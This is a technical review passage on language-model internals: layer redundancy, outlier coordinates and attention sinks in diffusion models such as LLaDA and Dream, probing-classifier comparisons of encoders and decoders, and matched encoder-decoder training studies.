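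LLaDA's early layers are also useful. When Goel and colleagues skipped eight layers and allowed the skipped layers to be consecutive, LLaDA's GSM8K score fell from 94% to 40% of its original value. Its performance evidently depends on the combined effect of small changes in successive layers.

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) also removed layers from LLaDA, in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, and reached a more cautious conclusion. Removing a single layer reduced accuracy from 70% to 61% on average, and removing layers 1 to 4 together reduced it to zero. They tested only ten problems, so each one changes accuracy by ten percentage points. The first layer also changes the hidden state much more than the next few layers do, so removing it alone could explain much of the drop to zero.

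### One dominant coordinate

Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, traced much of the similarity between LLaDA's layers to a single coordinate. They compared LLaDA with Llama-3.1-8B, which is a better match than Qwen2.5 because its architecture is nearly identical to LLaDA's, though its training text and tokeniser differ.

On 128 sequences of web text, coordinate 3848 of LLaDA's activations was up to five times as large as the next largest outlier. It was large at every position and through roughly the first half of the layers, so it is an outlier dimension, like those in BERT and GPT-2, rather than a massive activation confined to a few tokens. In Llama, by contrast, the largest coordinate changed at almost every layer.

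Leaving out this coordinate greatly reduced the cosine similarities between LLaDA's layers, whereas leaving out Llama's largest coordinate barely changed Llama's. LLaDA's layers were still more alike than Llama's, so the coordinate accounts for much of the similarity but not all. The coordinate may also explain why neighbouring tokens in LLaDA look so similar, since they share the same large value.

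Conzelmann and colleagues then removed the coordinate from the model itself. LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of GSM8K problems fell from 83% to 0%, and in one example it repeated the word "buy". Removing Llama's largest coordinate reduced its accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

They describe the coordinate as an indispensable carrier of information, but also compare it to a constant bias. The second description seems more plausible, because a value that is nearly the same for every token can carry little information about a particular text. Removing a constant can still ruin a model whose later layers rely on it, and can also disrupt normalisation. In the example with one coordinate of 10 and the rest of length 1, setting the large coordinate to zero before normalisation makes the others about ten times as large afterwards. Replacing the coordinate with its average value, instead of removing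 it, would show whether its variation carries information.

The study also found that LLaDA tolerates compression unusually well. Storing its weights with only three bits each reduced its GSM8K score by 1.8%, compared with 64.7% for Llama. When the researchers removed half of the weights, LLaDA did better if more of the removed weights came from the early layers, while Llama did better if more came from the late ones. This is evidence, independent of cosines, that LLaDA depends less on the detail of its early layers.

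To find the cause, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, one with next-token prediction and the other with masked diffusion. They averaged the cosine similarities between layers separately for the first four layers and the last four.

| Model | First four layers | Last four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion | 0.877 | 0.787 |
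| Next-token prediction | 0.818 | 0.829 |

As with LLaDA and Llama, the diffusion model's early layers were more alike than the causal model's, and its late layers were less alike. Training text and tokeniser cannot explain this difference. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute it to the training objective, but they also gave the diffusion model bidirectional attention, so the attention mask could be responsible instead. The gap is fairly small, and they do not report how much it varies between random seeds.

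The small diffusion model had no dominant coordinate, so early layers can be similar without one. Conzelmann and colleagues say they expected this because earlier work found such outliers only in models with more than 6.7 billion parameters. Size is not a full explanation, since BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2 are far smaller and have strong outlier dimensions. It is still unclear why LLaDA developed its dominant coordinate.

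### Attention sinks that move

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) reports attention sinks in LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA, a version of LLaDA trained further on images and text. In LLaDA and Dream, the sinks often moved from one generation step to the next.

In LLaDA, whitespace tokens and mask tokens each made up about 37% of the attention sinks, and the main sink tended to move right as the model filled in successive blocks. Dream's sinks often began at the rightmost mask token and moved left. MMaDA's sinks mostly stayed in place, so bidirectional attention and masked diffusion do not always produce moving sinks.

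Dream's attention sinks move much more during generation than Qwen2.5's, although the two models have similar layer profiles. In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the sinks' positions at each step, weighted by the attention each sink received, and measured how much this average varied during generation. The variance was orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

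Much of this contrast comes from how the models generate text. In a diffusion model, unlike a causal one, each step can change every hidden state, and a mask token that serves as a sink may become a word.

Rulli and colleagues also tested what happens when tokens can no longer attend to the sinks. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Sinks blocked | LLaDA | Dream | MMaDA | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
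| 0 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Blocking one attention sink left Llama almost unable to solve the problems but had little effect on the diffusion models. Rulli and colleagues suggest that bidirectional attention lets these models use other tokens instead, and that a damaged prediction gets a low probability, so the token stays masked until a later step.

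The test was less severe for the diffusion models, though, because the researchers identified the sinks at one step and blocked them at the next, by which time some would have moved. Llama's sink normally stays at the start of the text, so blocking it is much more likely to work. LLaDA's sinks often stay in place for several steps, so their movement probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Finding and blocking the sinks within the same step would show how much the movement matters.

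Moving sinks, like fixed ones, seem to let a head add little to the hidden state. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that moving sinks have short value vectors, with an average length of 2.36 in LLaDA, compared with 7.60 for other tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also trained diffusion models with an extra token that could attend only to itself but was visible to all the others, like the first token in a decoder. The models learned to direct much of their attention to it, and most of their scores improved. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose from 31.6% to 40.4%. The token worked about equally well at the start or the end of the text. Evidently, bidirectional models can also benefit from a fixed sink, which their attention mask does not provide.

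Some sinks also have hidden states with extremely large norms. Goel and colleagues report that most of the largest norms in the models they studied belong to rare sink tokens, often with norms above 1,000. LLaDA's attention is bidirectional, like BERT's, but LLaDA normalises only a copy of the running sum. This is further evidence that BERT lacks such vectors because of its normalisation.

### What Dream keeps from Qwen2.5

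Conzelmann and colleagues also found nearly identical patterns of layer similarity in Dream and Qwen2.5, which they attribute to how little the weights changed during diffusion training. That training used only about 3% as many tokens as Qwen2.5's own, and Ye and colleagues designed it to preserve Qwen's knowledge, so the resemblance is unsurprising. Longer training, or training that did less to preserve that knowledge, might have removed it.

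Layers can also change what they do while their profiles stay similar. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) estimates how much each connection between a model's components contributes to its answers. It compares the 1,000 most important connections in Qwen2.5 and Dream, using only problems that both models solved.

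One task was to name the right person in a short story, which requires only the preceding text. The two models shared about 320 of the 1,000 connections on this task. Another task, Countdown, was to combine given numbers to reach a target number, which requires planning ahead. On Countdown, the models shared only about 16 connections, and the average depth of the important components moved from layer 16.5 in Qwen2.5 to layer 4.8 in Dream. In the naming task, the average depth moved slightly later, from layer 17.5 to 20.4.

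Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves the old computation where left-to-right processing is enough and reorganises it elsewhere. The change in depth supports this, and it also occurred in DiffuLLaMA, a diffusion model made from Llama 2. The shared connections fit this conclusion less well, because Qwen2.5 and Dream shared more of them (about 370) when filling in a missing phrase, which requires text on both sides, than in the naming task.

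Dream therefore appears to do much of its computation for Countdown in its early layers, even though the cosine similarities between its layers resemble Qwen2.5's. This is a reason not to assume that diffusion training generally makes early layers unimportant.

### Attention mask, objective and training history

Dream and LLaDA both use bidirectional attention and learn to recover masked tokens, but only LLaDA has highly similar early layers and still works when many of them are removed. Bidirectional attention and masked diffusion are therefore not enough to produce this pattern in a model that starts from causal weights, as Dream does. Training history is the most likely reason for the difference, although the two models also differ in training text, tokeniser and the position from which they predict each token.

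Dream has Qwen2.5's architecture and tokeniser and was initialised from its weights, but its sinks move, unlike Qwen2.5's. The conversion must have caused this, whether through the new attention mask, the new objective or the new way of generating text. Training history seems to strongly influence how similar layers are to each other, but to have much less effect on whether sinks move.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the attention mask from that of the training objective. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) comes closer by varying the mask when converting a causal model. In a matched comparison, perplexity improved from 34.1 to 28.7 when attention stayed causal within the prompt and was bidirectional only in the text to be generated. The mask therefore affects how well a converted model predicts text, but perplexity doesn't measure how similar the layers are or where attention sinks appear.

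A model that learned to recover hidden tokens under causal attention would be more informative. If its early layers were as similar as LLaDA's, bidirectional attention would not be necessary for the effect. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) mentions one candidate, Any-Order GPT, which uses masked diffusion in a decoder-only design. The paper also proposes a conversion method that trains a diffusion model's hidden states to be similar to those of the original causal model throughout training. Models made this way would be poor evidence that causal patterns persist naturally, because their training enforces the resemblance.

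Studying other models could show whether the LLaDA results are typical. Nie and colleagues trained a causal model and a diffusion model of about 1.5 billion parameters with the same architecture and data, but compared only their test scores. Comparing their activations would avoid differences in training text and tokeniser, in larger models than Conzelmann and colleagues' pair. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces iLLaDA, another bidirectional model with 8 billion parameters trained from scratch. Its activations could show whether the dominant coordinate is peculiar to LLaDA. DiffusionGemma, which *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) uses to transcribe speech, replaces hidden words with random tokens instead of mask tokens. If its sinks also move, moving sinks do not depend on mask tokens that disappear during generation.

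## Probing classifiers: what can be read from each kind of model

Anisotropy, entropy and layer similarity describe how hidden states are arranged. To find out what information the states contain, researchers use probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a hidden state. In the largest comparison of this kind, small encoders did clearly better than small decoders, especially on grammar. But it probed only the last layer, where decoders are at a disadvantage. In the middle layers, BERT and GPT-2 score almost the same on the one grammatical property for which comparable figures are available.

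### Training and scoring a probe

To probe for part of speech, a researcher starts with sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The model processes the sentences with its weights fixed, and the researcher saves each word's hidden state **h** at a chosen layer. A typical linear probe has a weight vector **w**ₖ and a constant bₖ for each part of speech k, and computes

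p(k | **h**) = exp(**w**ₖ·**h** + bₖ) / Σ exp(**w**ⱼ·**h** + bⱼ),

where the sum is over all parts of speech j. For BERT-base, each weight vector has 768 numbers. Training adjusts them until the correct labels get high probabilities, and the researcher then scores the probe on sentences that it has not seen.

*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) trained each probe five times with different random seeds and scored classification tasks by macro F1. The F1 score for a label combines precision (how often the probe is right when it gives that label) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Macro F1 is the average over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. If 90 of 100 words are nouns and 10 are verbs, a probe that always answers "noun" has an accuracy of 0.90. Its F1 is 0.95 for nouns and 0 for verbs, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

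### The Holmes benchmark

Holmes consists of 208 English datasets that cover morphology (the structure of words), syntax, meaning, reasoning and discourse. Waldis and colleagues used it to probe 59 models and ranked them by mean winning rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against other models. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, five encoders won 52% of their comparisons and six decoders won 21%. The gap was largest for morphology and syntax.

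These percentages must include comparisons with models outside the two groups, and those models must have won more often. The 11 models average 35%, but they would average 50% if they were compared only with each other, because every win would be another model's loss. A winning rate also ignores margins, so a model that narrowly beats every rival on every dataset scores 100%.

Larger models did better. Pythia's winning rate rose from about 20% to 60% with size, and its morphology and syntax scores jumped once it had more than half a billion parameters. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved the winning rate by an average of 10% for morphology and 5% for syntax, but slightly lowered it for meaning and discourse. The effect on morphology ranged from −8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to +41% for UL2, a model with both an encoder and a decoder. This comparison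 included no encoder-only models.

In a narrower test, Waldis and colleagues measured part-of-speech accuracy for the 20 most common words. BERT and RoBERTa were more accurate and more consistent than GPT-2, and even Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did not match them. The researchers attribute this gap to causal attention, because a decoder's hidden state for a word such as "the" depends heavily on where the word occurs.

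The training objective is at least as plausible a cause, because the probes read only the last layer, where a decoder's state at "the" is used to predict the following word. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer gives only a partial picture. Marques and colleagues describe a study in which information about word meaning was most accessible around layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama 2, whereas in encoders the later layers are typically more informative. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which probes both kinds of model for psycholinguistic features, notes that recent work has begun to challenge the default use of the last layer.

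### Middle layers and last layers

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed every layer of 25 models, including BERT, GPT-2 and several recent decoders. Their probes recovered a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on English nouns, verbs and adjectives at five depths.

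| | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, BERT-base | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.951 |
| Inflection, GPT-2 small | 0.939 | 0.948 | 0.971 | 0.956 | 0.909 |
| Lemma, BERT-base | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| Lemma, GPT-2 small | 0.840 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.618 | 0.530 |

For inflection, BERT leads by 0.006 halfway through the network and by 0.042 in the last layer, so a study that probed only the last layer would find a gap seven times as large as at the halfway point.

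Even the last-layer gap seems to be specific to GPT-2 rather than common to decoders. The two larger GPT-2 models in the study score 0.912 and 0.915 at the last layer, so size barely helps. But Goldfish English, a decoder with 12 layers and 124 million parameters like GPT-2 small, scores 0.949, the same as BERT-large. Pythia-6.9B scores 0.953 and Llama-3-8B scores 0.962. Instruction tuning changed the last-layer score by at most 0.016 in any of the six decoders that Li and Subramani tested with and without it.

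Lemmas are harder for a linear probe to read in deeper layers of both BERT and GPT-2. This seems to conflict with Voita and colleagues' finding that a masked model recovers the identity of the current word in its top layers, but the two results may describe different aspects of word identity. Their method mostly picked up large differences between the states of frequent tokens. A linear probe can also use small differences, but here it had to distinguish thousands of lemmas, and rare words were the hardest.

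Lemmas are, if anything, easier to read from decoders than from encoders. In the last layer, the three encoders score between 0.309 and 0.531 and the decoders between 0.530 and 0.789. But most of the decoders are much larger, and their wider hidden states give a linear probe more dimensions to use. Within the GPT-2 family, the last-layer score rises with size from 0.530 to 0.609. Goldfish English scores 0.652 without that advantage, but its training text and tokeniser differ from BERT's.

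Comparing whole layer profiles is safer than comparing last layers, but the profiles also depend on the method. A well-known analysis of BERT found that information appears across the layers in the same order as in a traditional language-processing system, with parts of speech first, then sentence structure, then coreference (which words refer to the same thing). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) instead identified the attention heads essential for each task and calculated their average layer. That average was lower for phrase structure, semantic roles and coreference than for part of speech, which contradicts that order. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, used a probe that also accounts for token position, training rounds and random seeds. They found stronger regularities than layer depth and doubt that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.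 A claim that encoders process grammar earlier than decoders would therefore need evidence from the same probe on both.

### Control tasks

A probe can score well by memorising words. If "walked" appears in its training sentences, it can learn to associate that word with "past tense", even if the model does not represent tense. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task to check for this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so that "walked" and "teapot" might both belong to category 3, and then trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe's accuracy on them comes from recognising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

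Li and Subramani report accuracy and selectivity, and subtracting one from the other gives the control accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, BERT-base, 0% depth | 0.934 | 0.586 | 0.348 |
| Inflection, BERT-base, 50% depth | 0.977 | 0.421 | 0.556 |
| Inflection, BERT-base, 100% depth | 0.951 | 0.342 | 0.609 |
| Inflection, GPT-2 small, 50% depth | 0.971 | 0.430 | 0.541 |
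| Lemma, BERT-base, 50% depth | 0.665 | 0.531 | 0.134 |
| Lemma, GPT-2 small, 50% depth | 0.671 | 0.519 | 0.152 |

Halfway through the network, BERT and GPT-2 have similar selectivity on both tasks, so memorisation by the probe does not seem to be hiding a large difference between them.

Selectivity can be misleading, however. For inflection in BERT, it rises from 0.348 in the first layer to 0.609 in the last, while accuracy rises by only 0.017. Nearly all of the increase comes from a fall in control accuracy, because individual words become harder to recognise. The last layer therefore does not contain much more information about inflection than the first. Selectivity is low for lemmas because finding a lemma largely consists of recognising a word, which the control task also requires, so the low value isn't a sign of failure.

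More flexible probes can memorise more easily. Li and Subramani also trained probes with a hidden layer, which often recovered lemmas more accurately but were no more selective, and were frequently less so. They attribute much of the extra accuracy to memorisation.

Waldis and colleagues also ran control tasks and found an average selectivity of 0.31. To save computation, they ran them only on models with 10 million to 200 million parameters. Their results for large decoders lack this check, even though wide hidden states may make it easier for a probe to memorise.

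The inflection scores have another limitation that a control task does not fix. Both models already score above 0.93 at 0% depth, which suggests that the inflection can usually be identified from the form of the word. The task therefore barely tests what a model gains from context, and models with near-equal scores on it could still differ on properties that depend on the rest of the sentence.

### Which token to read

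Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of sentences that begin "The light faded" and "The light suitcase". "Light" is a noun in the first and an adjective in the second, but only the next word shows which. A probe that reads a decoder's state at "light" can't be right more than half the time, whereas a probe that reads an encoder's state there could be right every time.

The attention mask causes this gap, but the decoder may still encode which meaning of "light" is intended at a later token. A probe trained on the sentence's last token could recover that meaning and eliminate the gap.

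Reading only the last token can also create a gap between the two kinds of model. A decoder's last state comes after the whole sentence and is used to predict the next token, so the part of speech of an earlier word may be hard to recover from it. For properties of a single word, comparing that state with an encoder's state at the word itself would favour the encoder. For a property of the whole sentence, such as its sentiment, the last token may suit the decoder better than any other position. Averaging over all tokens, as Waldis and colleagues do for whole sentences, again mixes decoder states that have little context with ones that have a lot.

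One way around the problem is to give a decoder the text twice and read only the second copy, where every word follows a complete version of the text. *Decoding Partial Differential Equations* (García-de-Herreros, Slusallek and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models adapted to physical simulations, where the model predicts a later state of a system from a sequence of measurements. RoBERTa and BERT made smaller errors overall than GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on three of four datasets. Using larger decoders barely narrowed the gap, but doubling the sequence closed it.

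The result suggests that the decoders lacked context rather than capacity. But these models were trained further on equations, and doubling the input also gave them more computation, so the result may not hold for probes on ordinary text. Decoders may also gain less from doubled input on ordinary text. Li and Subramani cite a study of multilingual encoders in which preceding context was more useful than following context for predicting morphology.

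A fair protocol would probe every layer of both models and choose each model's best layer on separate data. It would probe the last token of each word, first in the original text and then in the second copy of a doubled text, using the same texts for both models. It would report results separately for words that need later context and words that do not. If a gap appeared only in the original text and only for words that need later context, missing context would be the likely cause. A gap that remained in the doubled text would be better evidence that the models represent the property differently.

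### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can recover information that the model itself never uses. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for this by removing the information and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. If a probe reads a property along a single direction **w** of length 1, the simplest way to remove it is to replace each hidden state **h** with

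**h** − (**h**·**w**)**w**.

For **h** = (3, 4) and **w** = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4). The new state has no component along **w**, and the model continues its computation from that state. If its predictions stay the same, it was not relying on that direction, though it may have the same information elsewhere. If the predictions get worse, the researcher still has to check that removing a random direction harms them less.

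Li and Subramani used a different intervention, adding vectors to the hidden states to push them towards another inflection, such as from singular to plural. In most models, this changed the probe's prediction in 98% to 100% of cases. They acknowledge that they measured the effect on the probe, not on the model's output text. Moving a state far enough towards the average state for plural nouns should make a linear probe predict "plural" whether or not the model uses that direction, so the high success rate is weak evidence about the model.

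Stronger causal evidence exists for each kind of model, but on different properties. According to Li and Subramani, Lasri and colleagues showed in 2022 that BERT relies on linear representations of grammatical number to make verbs agree with their subjects. For decoders, Marques and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Scott and colleagues, who replaced hidden states and removed layers in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The states for the two senses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers and became similar again by the last layers, even though the models' predictions for the two senses continued to diverge. Comparing last-layer geometry could therefore miss a distinction that affects what a decoder writes.

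A direct comparison would remove information about grammatical number from the activations of both BERT and GPT-2, then count the agreement errors each model makes. Similar probe scores alone do not show that the two models depend on this information equally.

Probe scores can also be a poor guide to how a model answers direct questions. Waldis and colleagues ranked 40 decoders on the same grammatical tasks by probing and by prompting, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.05). Most of the prompted scores were below chance, so the prompts may have been a bad test of grammar. The probe rankings agreed moderately with rankings on broader tests of knowledge and reasoning.

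### Predicting hidden states from properties

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual design. Their encoding probe takes known properties of a word as input and predicts the hidden state. Its error is the unexplained variance,

UV = (sum of squared prediction errors) / (total sum of squares).

The probe is fit with all the properties, then fit again without one group of them. The rise in UV measures how much that group contributes beyond the others.

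An encoding probe can give a very different answer from an ordinary probe. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first represents topic and is 10 for words about animals and −10 for other words. The second represents part of speech and is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. All four combinations are equally common. An ordinary probe recovers both properties perfectly. The encoding probe has a UV of 0 when given both properties as inputs. Leaving out topic raises UV to 100/101 = 0.99, while leaving out part of speech raises it to only 0.01.

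Shen and colleagues studied wav2vec2, a speech model. An ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer, but the speech sounds contributed more to the hidden states. After they trained the model further to identify speakers, a probe could still read speech sounds from the top layers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variance in the hidden states.

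The method also helps with correlated properties. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so an ordinary probe may predict it just by recognising the word. In BERT-base, removing syntax from the encoding probe while keeping word information raised UV at every layer, so the hidden states contain some syntactic information beyond what the probe's word vectors supply. Removing the word information raised UV more.

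That ranking is uncertain. Shen and colleagues caution that a group of properties can seem more important because it consists of more numbers or describes the words in more detail. Their word vectors are also fixed summaries of each word, so the syntactic labels might capture details of word identity that the vectors lack.

The main experiments include no decoder. In GPT-2, a few outlier dimensions account for much of the variance, so if the method were applied there, UV could mostly measure how well the properties predict those dimensions. Standardising each dimension first would prevent this. Like an ordinary probe, the encoding probe is purely observational, so a property that explains 1% of the variance may still be essential to the model's predictions.

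### Which differences between the families remain

The best-established difference is that an encoder's state at a word can include information from later words. No choice of probe can make up for the lack of that information in a decoder's state at the same word. Later words could be decisive for identifying the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "light", but they make little difference to inflection, which both models represent almost equally well in their middle layers.

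The encoders' lead in Holmes holds for the last layers of small released models, so BERT would often be the better choice for labelling words from those layers without further training. The lead is weak evidence that encoders represent more grammar overall, because the comparison mixes the effect of the attention mask with that of the last layer's role, and the models also differ in training text and tokeniser.

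The result for the 20 most common words is harder to dismiss, because a decoder hundreds of times larger than BERT still did worse. An easy test would be to probe Llama 2's middle layers on the same words. If the gap closed there, the cause would probably be that the last layer is specialized for predicting the next word. If the gap closed only when the text was repeated and the probe read the second copy, missing context would be the better explanation.

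## Models trained as matched pairs, and what they can do

Several research groups have trained encoders and decoders on the same text with the same or nearly the same recipe, which removes most of the other differences between released models. In their experiments, encoders are better at classifying and retrieving texts, and decoders are better at most text-generation tasks. A decoder can overtake an encoder at representing whole sentences, but apparently only after far more pre-training. The internal statistics that researchers have measured on such models mostly do not predict these results.

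### Six pairs of models

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ettin, a suite of paired encoders and decoders in six sizes. The two models in each pair have the same configuration, training text and recipe, and differ only in attention mask and training objective. The 1-billion-parameter models were trained on about 667 billion tokens, and the smaller ones on 2 trillion.

The table covers three kinds of test. For MNLI, the models are fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MS MARCO, the retrieval test, measures how highly a model ranks the relevant passages for a search query. The generative score is the average over ten tasks without fine-tuning.

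| Parameters | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Retrieval, encoder | Retrieval, decoder | Generative, encoder | Generative, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
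| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

On MNLI, the encoder with 150 million parameters beats the decoder with 400 million. On the generative tasks, the decoder with 400 million parameters beats the encoder with 1 billion. Each model was trained only once, but encoders win on MNLI and decoders win on the generative tasks at all six sizes, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

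The training recipe is based on the one for ModernBERT, an encoder, so it might have favoured the encoders. Weller and colleagues answer this concern by showing that their decoders are also strong for their size. The largest decoder averages 59.0 on the generative tasks, compared with 56.6 for Llama 3.2 1B.

The generative average combines tasks with very different results. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the encoder's lead shrinks steadily with size, from 7.0 points in the smallest pair to 2.0 at 400 million parameters (35.6 to 33.6), and at 1 billion the decoder leads by 39.7 to 37.3. Guessing would score about 25, and the two smallest decoders score below that, so the encoders' lead at those sizes is weak evidence of scientific knowledge. On TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer, the largest decoder scores 29.3 and the largest encoder 7.6.

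Part of that gap may come from the way the encoders generated text. Weller and colleagues put three mask tokens at the end of the text, had the encoder fill in the first, and repeated the process. They note that this method could be improved. But the method doesn't explain the whole gap, because encoders they trained further to generate text from left to right also did worse than the decoders at the larger sizes.

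### Training on the opposite objective

Developers often turn a decoder into an encoder instead of training an encoder from scratch, because the best available decoders are much larger and were trained on more text. *LLM2Vec* (2024) describes a well-known method, which gives the decoder bidirectional attention, trains it to predict masked tokens, and then trains it to give similar texts similar embeddings. As in Dream, the model predicts each masked token from the hidden state at the position before it.

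Weller and colleagues tested the masked-token stage with 50 billion tokens, about five times as many as *LLM2Vec* used, though they trained their largest models on only a third of that. The 400-million-parameter decoder's MNLI score fell from 88.2 to 87.6, still well below the encoder's 91.3. Its retrieval score rose from 39.9 to 41.4, compared with 42.2 for the encoder. At 1 billion parameters, the converted decoder almost matched the encoder on retrieval, scoring 43.2 against 43.4.

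Converting encoders into decoders was less successful than the reverse. Causal training raised the largest encoder's generative average from 50.7 to 52.2, far below the decoder's 59.0. The converted encoder beat the decoder on a version of MMLU, by 37.0 to 27.0, but solved only 18.9% of GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 32.0% for the decoder.

These results suggest that the first training objective has lasting effects, much as Dream kept Qwen2.5's pattern of layer similarity. But the conversion used only 50 billion tokens, 2.5% of what the smaller Ettin models had already been trained on, so a longer conversion might have closed more of the gap.

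### What matching leaves unmatched

In Ettin, as in any matched pair, the mask and the objective still change together. The number of predictions also differs. The encoders predicted 30% of tokens for most of training and 15% in the last phase. Over 2 trillion tokens this comes to

0.30 × 1.95 trillion + 0.15 × 0.05 trillion = 0.59 trillion predictions,

while the decoders made almost 2 trillion. Giving the encoders as many predictions would have required about 3.4 times as much text or computation, and the models would then no longer match in those respects. The encoders' lead on MNLI and retrieval is more impressive in this light, whereas their weaker generative scores could partly reflect the smaller number of predictions.

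### Separating the mask from the objective

Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, varied bidirectional attention and bidirectional context separately by moving masked tokens to the end of the text while keeping their original position vectors. For example, "They found bats sleeping" with "bats" masked becomes "They", "found", "sleeping" and then a mask token marked as position three. The mask token can draw on "sleeping" even under causal attention, because "sleeping" now comes before it, but the hidden state for "found" still can't draw on "sleeping".

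The attention rule has one adjustable number, n. The token at place i in the sequence can draw on the token at place j if

j ≤ max(i, n).

The first n tokens can all attend to one another, and each later token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Attention is therefore causal when n = 0 and fully bidirectional when n equals the length of the text. Values in between give a prefix model.

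Artetxe and colleagues trained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The table gives average accuracy on six language-understanding tasks for the 355-million-parameter models, which they fine-tuned once with each mask.

| Objective | Attention in pre-training | Causal fine-tuning | Bidirectional fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Causal | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| Next token after a prefix | Bidirectional within the prefix | 85.8 | 86.2 |
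| Masked tokens | Causal | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| Masked tokens | Bidirectional | 81.0 | 88.0 |

Bidirectional attention seems to matter more for these tasks than the masked objective. Under causal attention, switching the objective from next tokens to masked tokens lowers the best score slightly, from 85.8 to 85.2. Also making the attention bidirectional raises it to 88.0. But the prefix model, which combines some bidirectional attention with next-token prediction, reaches only 86.2. Artetxe and colleagues suggest that models need to be trained to predict tokens from the context on both sides to make good use of bidirectional attention.

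This decomposition is imperfect because the masked models made predictions for only 15% of tokens, and the prefix models made fewer predictions than the ordinary decoder. Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also trained the masked model with causal attention at only the two smallest sizes. But the ordinary encoder still outscored the ordinary decoder at 6.7 billion parameters, 91.0 to 88.6.

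Without fine-tuning, the ordinary decoder was better at tasks. At 6.7 billion parameters, it averaged 69.0% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 67.8% for a causal model that learned to predict both next and masked tokens, and 67.2% for one that also had a bidirectional prefix.

A decoder can even do well at an encoder's own training task, filling a gap in a text, if it has another way to use the words after the gap. Artetxe and colleagues inserted each of 32 candidate words, had the decoder score every complete text, and chose the most probable. The 6.7-billion-parameter decoder found the missing word 78.0% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the encoder choosing from the same candidates. The decoder needed 32 passes through the network where the encoder needed one, so the two models differ on this task largely in how much compute they use.

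### The cost of switching masks

The table also shows that the ordinary decoder loses almost nine points if its mask becomes bidirectional only at fine-tuning. At 6.7 billion parameters, it still loses more than eight. Devlin and colleagues noticed the same problem in 2018 when they trained a left-to-right version of BERT for comparison. They kept the causal mask during fine-tuning because removing it made the results worse. Even with the causal mask, that model did worse than the masked language model on every task.

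Switching to bidirectional attention doesn't hurt all decoders equally. *LLM2Vec* reports that Mistral-7B performs well with it without any further training. *GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) found that a small causal model gained 0.7 points on MNLI from a bidirectional mask, which was within the variation between fine-tuning runs.

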